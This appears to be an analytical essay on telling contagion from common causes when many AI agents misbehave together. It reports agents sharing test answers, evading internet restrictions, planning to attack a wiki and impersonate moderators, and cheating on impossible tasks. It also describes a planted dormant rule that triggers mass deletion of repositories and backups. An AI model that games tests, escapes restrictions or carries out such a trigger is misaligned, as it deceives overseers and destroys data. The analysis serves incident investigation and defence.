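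According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's posted 18,000 messages on a public wiki over six weeks, a count based on the researchers' reconstruction of individual posts. The agents shared test answers and ways around the restrictions on their internet access, and discussed how to attack the wiki and impersonate its moderators. They signed with 3,700 names, but the number of agents may differ because an agent can use more than one name.

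An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face. If the two groups of agents had no contact, their resemblance suggests a shared cause such as training. But the wiki was public, and the researchers worked from what the agents left there, which doesn't show everything the agents had read beforehand. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers soon found more sites that agents had used.

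METR notes that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards. OpenAI's training can't be the whole explanation for those, although other companies may train their agents in similar ways.

### Ten agents with the same flaw

A shared cause can look exactly like contagion. Suppose ten agents use the same file-cleaning skill, with a bug that makes it delete files it should keep. Each agent runs the skill once, at a random time between 9:00 and 9:30, and then announces on a shared channel what it did. All ten read the channel, but the announcements don't affect their behaviour.

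Agent 7 happens to run the skill first, and the other nine run it later. Each of the nine reads a message from an agent that has already gone wrong before going wrong itself. An investigator who assumes that agents go wrong only because of messages will find a time-respecting path from agent 7 to each of the others, and no agent upstream of agent 7 that went wrong earlier. The investigator will conclude that agent 7 is the attacker.

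That conclusion depends entirely on which agent ran first. If the same thing happens the next day, the investigator has a 90 percent chance of accusing a different agent. The log also fits 362,880 possible infection trees (histories of which agent infected which), all of them false. The second agent to fail has one possible infector, the third has two, and so on up to nine for the last, which gives 1 × 2 × … × 9 = 362,880 trees.

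The repaired theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that only a message can compromise an agent that isn't on the list of attackers. Removing agent 7 would save the files it was about to delete, but the other nine would still fail. If INFA-Guard replaced agent 7 with a copy of agent 3, the copy would have the same bug.

### Telling contagion from a common cause

The timing of failures provides some evidence. In the example, the gaps between failures are equal on average. If the failure were contagious instead, and each compromised agent were equally likely to compromise each clean one, the first gap would be about 2.8 times as long on average as the gap in the middle. This is because the failure could spread across only 1 × 9 = 9 pairs of agents at first, but across 5 × 5 = 25 pairs once half the agents had failed. But individual gaps vary so much that ten agents are too few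 to tell the two cases apart.

In a larger group, a rising curve can have other causes. Participation in the Hugging Face board grew partly because OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July.

The timing of posts can also reveal human involvement that the graph leaves out. Li (2026) studied posts on Moltbook, where agents had appeared to found religions and declare hostility towards humanity. Many of these agents ran on OpenClaw, which wakes an agent at regular intervals, so an agent acting on its own should post fairly regularly. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap, and classed agents scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by a human. By this measure, 15.3 percent of active agents were autonomous and 54.8 percent were influenced by a human. Li concludes that humans were behind most of the striking behaviour.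 Irregular posting is indirect evidence, though, since an agent's workload may also vary.

Records of what each agent read are more useful than timing alone. An agent that misbehaved before it read anything from a misbehaving agent can't have picked up the behaviour from one. For instance, PHASEONE10841 had the idea of a message board without knowing about the earlier one. This test requires a complete record of what the agent read. METR estimated that it had most of the relevant messages, but agents also exchanged some files through outside services. The test also can't show that the behaviour did spread, because an agent that read a misbehaving agent's message first may have been about to misbehave anyway.

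To find out whether messages affected agents' behavior, an investigator has to compare agents that saw them with similar agents that didn't. METR's analysis covers only agents that used the board, so it doesn't allow this comparison. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of other agents, but comparing the two groups directly could be badly misleading, because agents with impossible tasks were more likely both to find the board and to cheat.

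Suppose 200 agents have impossible tasks and 800 have solvable ones, and reading the board has no effect on cheating:

| Task | Read the board | Of these, cheated | Did not read it | Of these, cheated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 180 | 144 (80%) | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Solvable | 40 | 2 (5%) | 760 | 38 (5%) |
| All | 220 | 146 (66%) | 780 | 54 (7%) |

The board did not change how often agents cheated. Overall, agents that read it cheated more than nine times as often as those that didn't, but the difference disappears when the investigator compares agents with the same kind of task.

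Agents may differ in ways that nobody recorded, so an experiment is more reliable. An investigator could restart agents from just before they found the board, then show half the real board and half an empty one. If 80 percent cheated with the real board and 50 percent with the empty one, the messages would account for about 30 of every 80 cheaters. METR couldn't run this experiment on the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access.

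### A fault that waits for a signal

Agents can also fail together because somebody planted a fault in them for that purpose. Matsuoka describes a company that uses the same agent on developers' laptops, on its build servers and for managing its cloud services. All the copies share an add-on or a memory record that contains a dormant rule. Under this rule, an agent that encounters certain terms together must pass the rule on and then delete every repository and backup it can reach. The agents work normally for months, until somebody sends a routine-looking email containing those terms and the agents retrieve it automatically.

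In Matsuoka's model, an agent behaves normally when a trigger condition T is 0 and maliciously when T is 1. T depends on the agent's current input, its surroundings (such as documents it has retrieved), its memory, and its software and permissions. Testing the agent's language model in a chat window changes most of these conditions, so T may stay at 0 throughout the test.

Suppose 40 agents have the dormant rule, 30 of them read the email, and 12 of those 30 have permission to delete files. Those 12 start deleting files at about the same time. The other 18 can't delete anything but could still pass the rule on, and the 10 that didn't read the email remain dormant. Even if no agent passes the rule on, 12 agents have failed, and there is no spread for the epidemic models to measure.

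As with any dormant payload, an investigator tracing back from the 12 agents may stop at the email and miss whoever planted the rule. Removing either the email or the rule from a replay of the incident would prevent the deletions, so an investigator who tested only one would find only one of the two causes. Restoring the agents from a backup might also restore the rule.

In the evidence he reviewed up to 5 August 2026, Matsuoka found no publicly documented case that went through every stage, from a planted dormant rule to coordinated destruction. Researchers have demonstrated the separate stages in experiments, often with high success rates, but those results don't show how often the whole sequence would work. The lack of a public case isn't strong reassurance, because Matsuoka didn't attempt an exhaustive survey and a dormant rule is meant to go unnoticed. The Hugging Face attack isn't a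 documented case of the full sequence, because neither report describes anyone planting a hidden rule in those agents.

### Calling the first cause a source

The trace-back claim can still hold in all of these cases if "attacker" is replaced with "source". One option is to define the source as the first agent to misbehave, much as PropGuard does. Every group in which misbehaviour spreads has such an agent, so the claim would be true, but finding a source would no longer suggest that anyone attacked the system.

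It may also be unclear which agent to name as the source. In the Hugging Face attack, different agents started the board, found the credentials and discovered the malicious dataset. In the faulty-skill example, each of the ten agents went wrong independently, so all ten are sources and accusing only agent 7 is still a mistake.

The other option is to make the shared fault a node in the graph, as with shared files. All ten traces then end at the faulty skill, which is what the operator has to fix. For the Hugging Face attack, the graph would need nodes for the training runs and the impossible tasks. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to check whether the misbehaviour goes back to particular training runs. OpenAI found that serious unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply over one of the runs that contributed to the main model. The rise is a reason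 to examine that run more closely, but it doesn't by itself show which tasks or rewards were responsible.

Once the graph includes shared faults, it rules out much less. If ten agents run on the same model, the model is upstream of all ten, including those that behave well. The detector INFA-Guard can also dismiss an alarm about an agent when no suspicious agent is nearby. That rule becomes unreliable if a fault in the model can compromise any agent at any time, because an isolated alarm may well be real.

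"Source" would also cover a criminal who planted a backdoor, a developer whose training rewarded the wrong behaviour, and an agent that misread a table. An operator would respond to each differently, perhaps by calling the police, retraining the model or correcting a number. To choose the right response, an investigator needs evidence beyond the path, such as who published the add-on or what instructions the first agent had. The instructions for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were the rules of a test.
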